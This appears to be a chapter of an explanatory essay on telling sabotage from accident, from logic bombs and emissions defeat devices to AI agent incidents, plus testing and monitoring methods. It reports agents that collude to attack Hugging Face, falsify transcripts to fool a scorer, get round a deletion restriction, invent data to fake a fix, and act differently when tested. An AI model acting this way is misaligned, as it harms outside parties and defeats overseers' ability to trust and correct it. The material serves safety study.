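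Siemens paid Tinley for the repairs. When a problem arose in May 2016 while he was out of town, he gave the staff the password to the spreadsheets, and they found the logic bombs. Tinley pleaded guilty in July 2019. Varine's *Harrison City man pleads guilty to 'logic bombing' Siemens software* describes the scheme as an attempt to drum up extra contract work. Tinley paid Siemens $42,000 in restitution, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

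The code was much stronger evidence of sabotage than the money Tinley earned from the failures. A spreadsheet for managing orders has no use for an instruction that makes it malfunction after a certain date, and this one was behind a password held by Tinley, who was paid to fix the spreadsheet. His financial gain does little to distinguish sabotage from bad programming, because even honest repair contractors earn more when things break.

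### Cars that ran clean in the laboratory

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two Volkswagen diesel models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than US limits allowed, although the cars had passed the official laboratory tests. Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions were responsible. It recalled cars to update their software, but further tests showed little improvement. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen explained the discrepancy. In September 2015, the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the tests.

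According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015, the software detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software reduced their effect, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to up to 40 times the permitted level.

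Until Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, its cars' high emissions could have been caused by a malfunction, since a worn part or a cold engine can also make a car dirtier on the road than in a laboratory. It was harder to explain innocently why the software made the engine run cleaner when the steering wheel stayed still. There was no technical reason for this, but Volkswagen had a commercial one, because the wheel stays still during official tests. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

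According to the statement of facts in the plea agreement, hardware began to fail around 2012 in some of the cars on American roads. Engineers suspected that the deceptive software was malfunctioning and keeping these cars in test mode during ordinary driving, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software to use the angle of the steering wheel to recognise road driving more reliably.

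The cars behaved differently during tests because they followed a rule, as the hand-written version of Arm D does. People at Volkswagen wanted the cars to pass, but the change in behavior does not mean that the cars were trying to. If a tester had turned the steering wheel during a laboratory test, a car with such a rule might have switched to road mode and failed while the instruments were still measuring. A system pursuing a pass would have kept its emissions low.

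### Trains that would not start

A dispute over Polish trains shows that the question is much harder to answer when nobody admits responsibility. In 2022, SPS, an independent workshop, serviced several Impuls trains built by Newag. Afterward the trains would not move, although the mechanics could find nothing wrong with them. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software.

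In December 2023, the researchers described code that disabled a train under certain conditions. One version did so after the train had stood for a long time at the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. Another reacted when someone replaced a component. The researchers also found an undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that made a disabled train usable again.

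They said one train also contained a scheduled failure. Its computer reported a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer presumably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", but the code checked the three numbers separately. All three conditions are true only from 21 to 30 November and from 21 to 31 December, a total of 21 days a year. The fault would disappear on 1 December, come back on 21 December and disappear again at New Year, a pattern that a worn compressor would not produce.

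If the researchers described the code correctly, somebody wrote it on purpose. The coordinates also suggest that this person had an interest in keeping trains out of rival workshops. A manufacturer that sells its own repairs has such an interest, but that does not prove that Newag wrote the code. Newag denies building any deliberate failures into its trains. It called the accusations slander by a competitor and suggested that somebody else had tampered with the software. To determine who wrote the code, investigators would need records from outside the trains, such as dated copies of the software from Newag's computers and a log of who installed each version.

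Newag sued SPS and the three researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the end of 2024, the case was still pending and no court had established who wrote the code.

### Incidents that users posted online

When an AI agent deletes files or ignores an order, investigators will not usually find a line of code that caused it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, and nobody can read these the way Siemens' staff read the spreadsheets. Investigators have to work from what the agent did and wrote.

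Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, built a collection of such cases from public posts. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users intend. Their collection also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only concealment or only an unwanted goal. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or an expression such as shock or fear, and each contained an image or a link to a chat.
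2. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts as irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9.
4. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, one of which accounted for 112 posts. This left 698 incidents.

| Score | Meaning, in brief | Incidents |
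|---|---|---|
| 5 | Scheming-related behaviour is likelier than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic or both unwanted and covert | 1 |
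| 9 | Unmistakable evidence of serious, covert and strategic behaviour | 0 |

The collection began with more than three million posts, but nearly three quarters of the incidents received the lowest qualifying score. Opus had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors and to score a post no higher than 3 if an ordinary error was at least as plausible as scheming.

The researchers compared Opus with two human experts on 52 posts, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus and the experts' joint scores. Opus evidently scored the posts much as the experts did. The comparison cannot show that any of them judged the agents correctly, because nobody could independently find out why the agents had acted as they did.

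The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for anything like this. The agent tried a second route when the first failed, as something pursuing a goal would. It may also have been imitating the angry posts that people write after such rejections. Giving the agent a rejection that nobody could reverse would be one way to separate these explanations, because an agent whose only goal was to get its change accepted would then have no reason to publish the post.

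The most damaging incidents were often weaker evidence of scheming. In one, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive that held years of photographs and client work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that poor understanding of instructions, or a failure to foresee consequences, may explain such cases better than a hidden goal. They call the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". An agent that deletes the wrong files may have a goal its user does not share, may have misunderstood the request, or may have lost track of an earlier instruction, and the result can be the same in all three cases.

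Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for some incidents. One agent noted that a restriction prevented it from deleting files, then found another way to delete them, which required understanding the restriction. But it may have deleted the files to finish the job its user had given it, in which case it disobeyed the restriction without having an aim of its own.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation as models improve. That seems right for simple commands, but a capable model can still receive instructions that leave out what it is allowed to do, as happened in AISI's tests in July 2026.

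Several posts include what looks like a confession. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have repaired a fault when it had not, and invented data to support the claim. It then said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Such a statement is poor evidence of motive, because a model writes it in answer to an accusation and may only be producing a plausible reply. A model also loses nothing by admitting to a motive it never had, whereas Tinley's guilty plea exposed him to prison.

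The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. This does not show that agents became more inclined to scheme, because the count would also rise by a factor of 4.9 if people used agents 2.45 times as much and were twice as likely to post good evidence when something went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for the total number of interactions, which is needed to calculate a deviation rate from the 319 incidents. The rate would be 3.2 per 100,000 sessions if there were ten million sessions that month, and 0.03 if there were a billion.

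### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Investigators had far better records of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

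Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing a single agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them compare what an agent told the others with what it had written in its reasoning.

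Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible by mistake, perhaps 30 to 40% by the test designers' estimate. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out what their flags had to be without solving anything. However, they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. From these facts, METR concluded that learning about the scorer seems to have been a stronger motive than stealing answers, which many of the agents considered useless because their tasks had no proper solution.

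The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks. Instead, they spent days researching the scorer. Their mistake is some of the best evidence in the case. An observer who knew only the real scoring rules would have expected them to submit their flags and stop, but one who took Dennett's intentional stance could have predicted the research from what the agents believed the test rewarded.

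The agents' pursuit of their own scores does not explain all of their behaviour. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. METR reports that agents joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. The review did not examine that training, so it leaves open whether the helpfulness was a goal, a habit or obedience to messages that looked like instructions.

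One episode resembles moving the counter in the warehouse. A leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs it had to break into. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, the leading agent seemed to lose interest in the attack. This would be good evidence that it had joined the attack for the sake of the test, but its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have used up its budget.

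The end of the attack is also hard to interpret. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, perhaps because the agents had found little that would help them with the scorer. But a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, about 01:30 that day, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Selection, missing records and reruns

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed them. Siemens found the logic bombs because a problem arose while Tinley was away. A contractor who never left town, or whose code deleted itself after each failure, might not have been caught. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often deliberate failures occur, and they probably over-represent saboteurs who made mistakes. The posts on X have a similar bias towards agents whose behaviour was dramatic and whose users were free to write about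 it, which excludes programmers bound by confidentiality agreements.

The choice of which agents to count also changes the rate within a single incident. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% took part. But if there were, say, 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of them. The higher figure covers agents that had already found the others and mostly wanted to cheat, while the lower one includes many that never had the opportunity. The transcripts came from the first group. OpenAI selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, then added 1,196 that mentioned the message board. These can show what the agents involved were thinking, but not what distinguished them from the thousands that kept to their tasks.

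At least one agent that knew about the attack refused to join. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the review posted on LessWrong, quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it called another agent's activity malicious. A case like this is valuable because an agent in much the same situation made a different choice. Finding out why would take many more such cases.

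Records can also be incomplete or false. METR estimates that its transcripts contain a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and investigators found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful falsifications. Other agents gained control over the system that stored the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that anyone altered the messages in a way that matters.

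The three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an assistant did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

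OpenAI also set the scope of the review and could remove confidential information from it, though METR says no undisclosed removal affected its conclusions. One reader on LessWrong objected to such terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that American accident investigators have. The review did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour.

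Above all, nobody reran the Hugging Face incident with one thing changed. Boeing could run a generator control unit in a laboratory, restart it and see whether that changed when it failed. OpenAI's investigators could not do the same with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. With access, they could have truthfully told one group of agents that nothing would check how they obtained their flags, and told another group nothing. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to understand the scorer, the first group should have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone.

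A partial rerun was possible because GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but the results would have been hard to interpret. Sol's agents had joined a discussion that the other model had started and dominated. If they had not misbehaved when run alone, that might only have been because nobody had invited them to join in.

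## Testing, verifying and deploying narrow systems

Engineers testing a machine before it enters service can rerun it as often as they like and change one thing at a time. They also have an easier question to answer than accident investigators. Warehouse operators need to know how many parcels will fall, whether a falling parcel could hurt someone, and how to prevent it. Much of this does not depend on whether Arm D has intentions, since a net catches a parcel whether the arm let go because of a worn cup, a counter or a quota.

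The cause of a malfunction matters when engineers want to predict how often a robot arm will fail in conditions they have not measured, such as a month with more heavy parcels. It also determines which repair will work, whether a second arm is a useful backup, and how much engineers can conclude from a test with no failures.

### Which failures get a rate

Safety engineers routinely include a rate for random hardware failures in their calculations. They can do so, according to a note in IEC 61508 quoted in the 2018 mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, because parts degrade by many mechanisms at different speeds, so equipment with many parts fails "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". According to another note, nobody can accurately predict systematic failures, and the standard counts every software failure as systematic.

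Some failures are hard to classify as random or systematic. In the same thread, Morgan (2018) called the definitions mystifying and gave the example of stray photons changing a bit in a computer's memory, which happens at a random time even though nothing has degraded. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the consultancy exida, reports that companies interpret the two classes completely differently, and that some put most of their failures in the systematic class. The committee behind the standard assumed that a design change would permanently fix a systematic failure, so there was no need to count it. A warehouse that reclassified 80 of Arm B's 100 drops as systematic and stopped counting them would report a rate of 0.2%.

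Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the standard also classifies failures by their effect and by how easily they can be detected. An arm that freezes while holding a parcel has failed safely, while one that drops it above a walkway has failed dangerously. Online diagnostics reveal some failures soon after they occur, but others stay hidden until someone tests for them.

Engineers disagree about whether software can have a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that it generally cannot, because software does not corrode or wear out and its chance of success is rarely the same on every run. The aviation software standard DO-178C supports their view by warning against using software levels to assign failure rates. The chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics still apply,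 because the inputs that make a program fail may arrive at random, as Arm C's heavy parcels do.

In an email to Tudor, Littlewood (2015) suggested talking about the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". Tudor had already agreed that the environment was almost certainly random, so this wording removes much of the disagreement. The remaining practical question is whether the tests represent the environment in which the machine will work.

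### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

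Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing that many runs without a failure. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6 replaces −3, and the same bound requires 4,600 clean runs. At 95% confidence, 300 clean parcels are enough to reject a failure rate of 1%, so Arm B would fail a 300-parcel test about 95% of the time.

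The rule holds only if every test has the same chance of failing, regardless of earlier results. Arm A does not meet this condition. Suppose its counter returns to zero whenever someone restarts it, and a tester switches it on each morning, tries 50 parcels and switches it off. After 60 days he has 3,000 trials without a failure, but the arm will still drop its hundredth parcel on the first full day of work.

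Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when a 16-bit counter returns to zero. Just before the failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.005% on the chance of failure, although the next run is certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they have not defined a proper trial. If engineers reset the memory before each run, earlier runs cannot affect later ones and the calculation is valid. He is right, but the warehouse must then reset the machine just as often in service. If only the tester resets it, as with Arm A, the tests will miss the fault.

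Running many copies does not solve the problem either. A thousand of HPE's drives could each have run for 1,000 hours, a million hours in total, without a failure, and none would have come near the 32,768th hour. Calendar dates cause a similar problem. A program that cannot handle 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor use this example to argue against statistical testing in general. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call it a textbook mistake, because the testers should have sampled all the dates on which the program would run.

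Rare inputs can break the rule as well. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe software that stops doing its normal job when a special combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. The supplier's records contain no such failures because nobody entered the combination during normal use. A new customer whose inputs differ only in occasionally including the combination will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that past and future inputs must have identical, not merely similar, distributions.

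If testers take 3,000 parcels at random from Arm C's belt, about 30 will be heavy and the arm will drop them all, so the testers will find the fault. They will miss it if they use only boxes of clothing, or if no heavy parcels arrive until the warehouse starts handling paint a month later.

The rule does not protect against a machine that behaves differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Suppose a system deviates on one ordinary occasion in ten but never when it detects a test, and it detects 999 tests out of 1,000. It will then deviate in only one test in 10,000, so the probability of 3,000 clean tests is about 0.74. After those clean tests, the rule would put its deviation rate below 0.1%, although the rate in ordinary use is 10%.

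Engineers can avoid this by checking a random sample of ordinary work, without any signal the machine could detect. This is easy with a parcel arm, because a scale under every cart can weigh what arrives, but harder with a language model, which may detect signs that its surroundings are simulated.

### How much testing is practical

IEC 61508 sets targets for safety functions, such as a light curtain that stops an arm when a worker reaches in. It defines four safety integrity levels, with one scale for functions that act occasionally on demand and another for those that act frequently or continuously. The table pairs the upper limit of each level with the failure-free record that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for 95% confidence.

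| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | 30 | Under 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | 300 | Under 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Under 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

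Testing works well for modest targets. Engineers can test an arm that lifts ten parcels a minute on 3,000 parcels in five hours. The computerised primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. The target could be modest because the reactor had other protection, including a separate hard-wired system.

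Testing an aircraft's flight controls for the required reliability would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

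A target as strict as one failure in a billion hours is not unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as the work goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The estimate had risen less than fourfold while total running time had risen nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, which leaves those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in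 5,000 years of running.

Daniels and Tudor answer that good development methods are enough. They say that in nearly 30 years of service, no airliner carrying passengers has been lost because software written to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. The record is impressive, but it took decades of flying to produce, so engineers cannot use such a record to show, before a new design's first flight, that its failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

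### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A company may test a language model on a few thousand questions and then let it answer billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at that larger scale from small tests. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is how often it would produce an unwanted answer over many attempts, instead of recording only whether it produced one. For a particular harmful sentence, they could calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear.

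The worst queries matter most, and the worst of 100,000 is usually worse than the worst of 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies that logarithm by about the same factor.

Suppose the top 1% of queries begins at an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Continuing the pattern gives:

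- top 0.01%: 4 × 2/3 ≈ 2.67, so the probability is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%
- top 0.001%: 2.67 × 2/3 ≈ 1.78, so the probability is 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%

Testers could use a thousand tests without a failure to predict a query that fails about once in 60 attempts. When forecasts for 90,000 queries were based on 900, 86% of the predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before their final training, all now several generations old.

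The method fits a line to only the ten worst queries in the test set, so a few unusual ones can distort the forecast. It also assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. It would probably miss failures set off by a hidden trigger like the maintenance mode, because testing more queries without the trigger does not necessarily bring any of them closer to failure.

Other researchers estimate the probability of a rare answer to a single query. Ordinary sampling takes 1/μ runs on average to produce an answer with probability μ, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, so a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause generation at intervals and devote more of their remaining runs to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the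 failure. They use signals from inside the model to identify these answers.

Dividing the path to a failure into stages reduces the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats a small probability as a product of larger ones, one for each stage. If one answer in 100 reaches a first warning sign, one in 100 of those reaches a second, and one in 100 of those fails, the overall probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 10,000 runs at each stage, or 30,000 in all, researchers would expect about 100 runs per stage to reach the next warning sign or, in the last stage, to fail. This method requires warning signs, and a failure that depends on a secret date has none until the date arrives.

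Dorman and Gillman (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce unwanted answers at a high rate, and that later training makes these answers rare. A model that rarely produces unwanted answers may therefore have had a much higher rate before that later training.

### Seeds, replays and busy servers

Planned noise is easier to test than other irregular behaviour, because engineers can record the seed and run the same sequence again. Suppose Arm B's 1% drop rate is planned noise, and the arm drops 115 parcels in a run of 10,000, which is within the normal range. If the seed accounts for only 95 of the drops, the other 20 have a different cause, and the engineers know which parcels to investigate.

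Engineers can also record what the arm's sensors measured and replay the recording through its software. If the software again commands the arm to let go, the software caused the drop. If it keeps the suction on, they should look for a leak, a power cut or something missing from the recording.

To make a system repeatable, the recording has to include everything that affects the software. Ladkin and Littlewood tell a story about the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup and uses the leftover contents to seed its random-number generator. Someone is said to have tidied up by setting that memory to zero, and the generator stopped working properly. Recording the old contents would have made the system repeatable without breaking it.

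Recording a language model's seed may not be enough to reproduce its answer, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, then gets 1,000 again after the next addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001. A tiny difference like this can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and with it the rest of the answer.

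Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that a server can give different answers to the same request mainly because it processes customers' requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the calculations. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines also released code designed to make the results independent of the batch size.

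Engineers can separate these influences by changing one at a time.

| Seed | Batch and software | What a difference between runs means |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Something is missing from the record, such as a clock or leftover memory |
| Same | Different batch size | The computation causes the difference |
| Different | Same, with repeatable computation | The planned noise causes the difference |

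Fixing the random seed makes a model's answers repeatable but doesn't necessarily make the model safer. A single seed shows engineers only one of the answers the model might give to an input, so they need to test many seeds to estimate how often it goes wrong. When they find a bad answer, they can reuse its seed to reproduce it and test a repair.

### What a model checker can prove

Probabilistic model checking calculates failure probabilities from a description of a machine instead of estimating them from test runs. The description lists the machine's possible states and the probability of moving from each state to another. The method suits a parcel-handling robot arm better than a chatbot because engineers can list everything the arm may do.

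Suppose an arm carries parcels fast. On each attempt, 97% of parcels reach the cart, 2% slip back onto the belt for another attempt, and 1% fall on the floor. Let x be the probability that a parcel eventually ends up on the floor. It can fall at once, or slip back and face the same risk again:

x = 0.01 + 0.02x

x = 0.01/0.98 ≈ 0.0102

This covers every possible number of attempts, including runs too long to test. Suppose the arm can also carry parcels slowly, and that when it does, 94.8% reach the cart, 5% slip back and 0.2% fall. If the arm always carries parcels slowly, x = 0.002/0.95, or about 0.0021.

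A model checker can also leave the choice of speed open and calculate the highest and lowest probabilities over every way of choosing, which here are 1.02% and 0.21%. The probability stays within these limits whether the arm chooses its speed by rolling a die, following a timer, or calculating what will help it meet its quota. An engineer can therefore rely on the upper limit without knowing whether the arm is an agent.

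The proof holds only for the actions in the description. If the arm can also open its gripper above the floor at any time, the highest probability is 100%. The description must also include any counter, date or parcel weight that affects the outcome. The 1% must be right too, but it comes from tests with the weaknesses already described. If a worn cup raises it to 2%, the limit doubles.

*Design for Validation* recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For the arm, that could mean making its safety depend on a strong net, which engineers can test with sandbags, instead of on the exact rate at which its cups wear out.

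A proof also cannot correct a bad requirement. Daniels and Tudor favour formal proof, but they call requirements the weak link in aviation software. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because a requirement prevented the ground spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. The software met the requirement, as Arm D does when it meets a quota counted on the belt.

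### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds, can reveal a scheduled malfunction in minutes. Engineers can test the 16-bit program by setting its counter to 65,530 and running it six times. They can test its calendar by setting the clock to just before midnight on 28 February in a leap year.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that it had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended. Tests with a good signal would not have revealed the dependency, no matter how many were run.

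Engineers can also use injected faults to measure how often an alarm misses a malfunction. If they make a robot arm drop 300 parcels and the alarm catches every drop, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for the share it misses. The bound covers only the kinds of drop they tried. For example, an alarm that relies on the sound of a box landing may miss a soft parcel, such as a bag of socks.

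In a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick, testers put 48 errors into the designs of six car functions. Three people looked for them, one by reading, one with an existing software tool and one with a tool based on formal proof. Each found all 48, and the person using the proof tool also found a 49th that nobody had planted. Daniels and Tudor report that the proof tool was 60 to 80% faster, but Tudor works for the company that makes it. Because all three people found every planted error, the trial could not show which method would miss fewer errors in a harder case.

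If a machine may be pursuing a goal, engineers can test it by rewarding the malfunction. They could give Arm B and Arm D extra credit for every parcel that falls. Arm B's drop rate would stay the same, but if Arm D is learning, it would gradually start dropping well-gripped parcels too. The engineers should run this test with sandbags in a closed area, because an arm that learns to drop things may keep doing so for a while afterward.

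### Two arms on every parcel

A warehouse might hold each parcel with two robot arms, either of which could carry it alone, so the parcel falls only if both let go. If each arm fails on 1% of parcels and the failures are independent, both fail on one parcel in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). The table shows how much this rate depends on the cause of the failures.

| Pair of arms | How often both let go |
|---|---|
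| Two of Arm B, with independent random failures | About once in 10,000 parcels |
| Two of Arm B, with the same rule and seed, started together | About once in 100 |
| Two of Arm A, started together | Once in 100 |
| Two of Arm A, started 50 parcels apart | Never |
| Two of Arm A, one of them changed to count to 101 | Once in 10,100 |
| Two of Arm C, each with a cut-out that releases parcels over 20 kg | Once in 100, if 1% of parcels are that heavy |

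Every arm in the table has a deviation rate of about 1%. If two arms run identical schedules and start together, the second adds cost but no protection. Starting their counters 50 parcels apart solves this until a power cut restarts both arms at once and puts the counters back in step.

Even a small shared cause can spoil the benefit of a backup. Suppose 5% of each arm's failures come from dips in a common power supply, which make both arms let go, and the rest are independent. The probability that both fail is then

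0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059

or about one in 1,700 parcels. That is nearly six times as often as with full independence.

Having different people write the software for each arm helps less than one might expect, because people make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007 per input, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have.

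A system can run three versions and take the majority output, so that it fails only if at least two are wrong. If the versions failed independently at the average rate, the probability of system failure would be about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 in a million, nearly 500 times lower than for a single version. Daniels and Tudor cite Hatton's analysis of the same experiment, which found an average improvement of five to nine times. This is still useful, but far less than the calculation assuming independence predicts.

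Testing can show that failures are dependent, but it can hardly ever show that very rare failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

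### Limits, monitors and safe stops

If engineers cannot prove that an arm will never drop a parcel, they can still limit the harm a drop does. They could fit a valve that releases the suction only while the gripper is above the belt or a cart, and wire its position switches directly to the valve, bypassing the arm's software. Neither a faulty counter nor a trained policy could then release a parcel above the walkway, though a torn cup could still drop one. Such limits are practical for narrow systems because there are few actions to consider. An agent that can run any command on a computer may find another way to get the same result, like the one that noticed a restriction and found a different way to delete files.

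A monitor needs to be independent of the machine it watches. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* defines a layer of protection as independent if engineers can demonstrate that no common cause could make it and the other layers fail together. A scale with its own power supply, placed under the carts, may meet this condition. A second program that uses the arm's own camera does not, because a dirty lens would cause errors in both. A copy of a language model is also a doubtful monitor of that model, since both have the same flaws from training.

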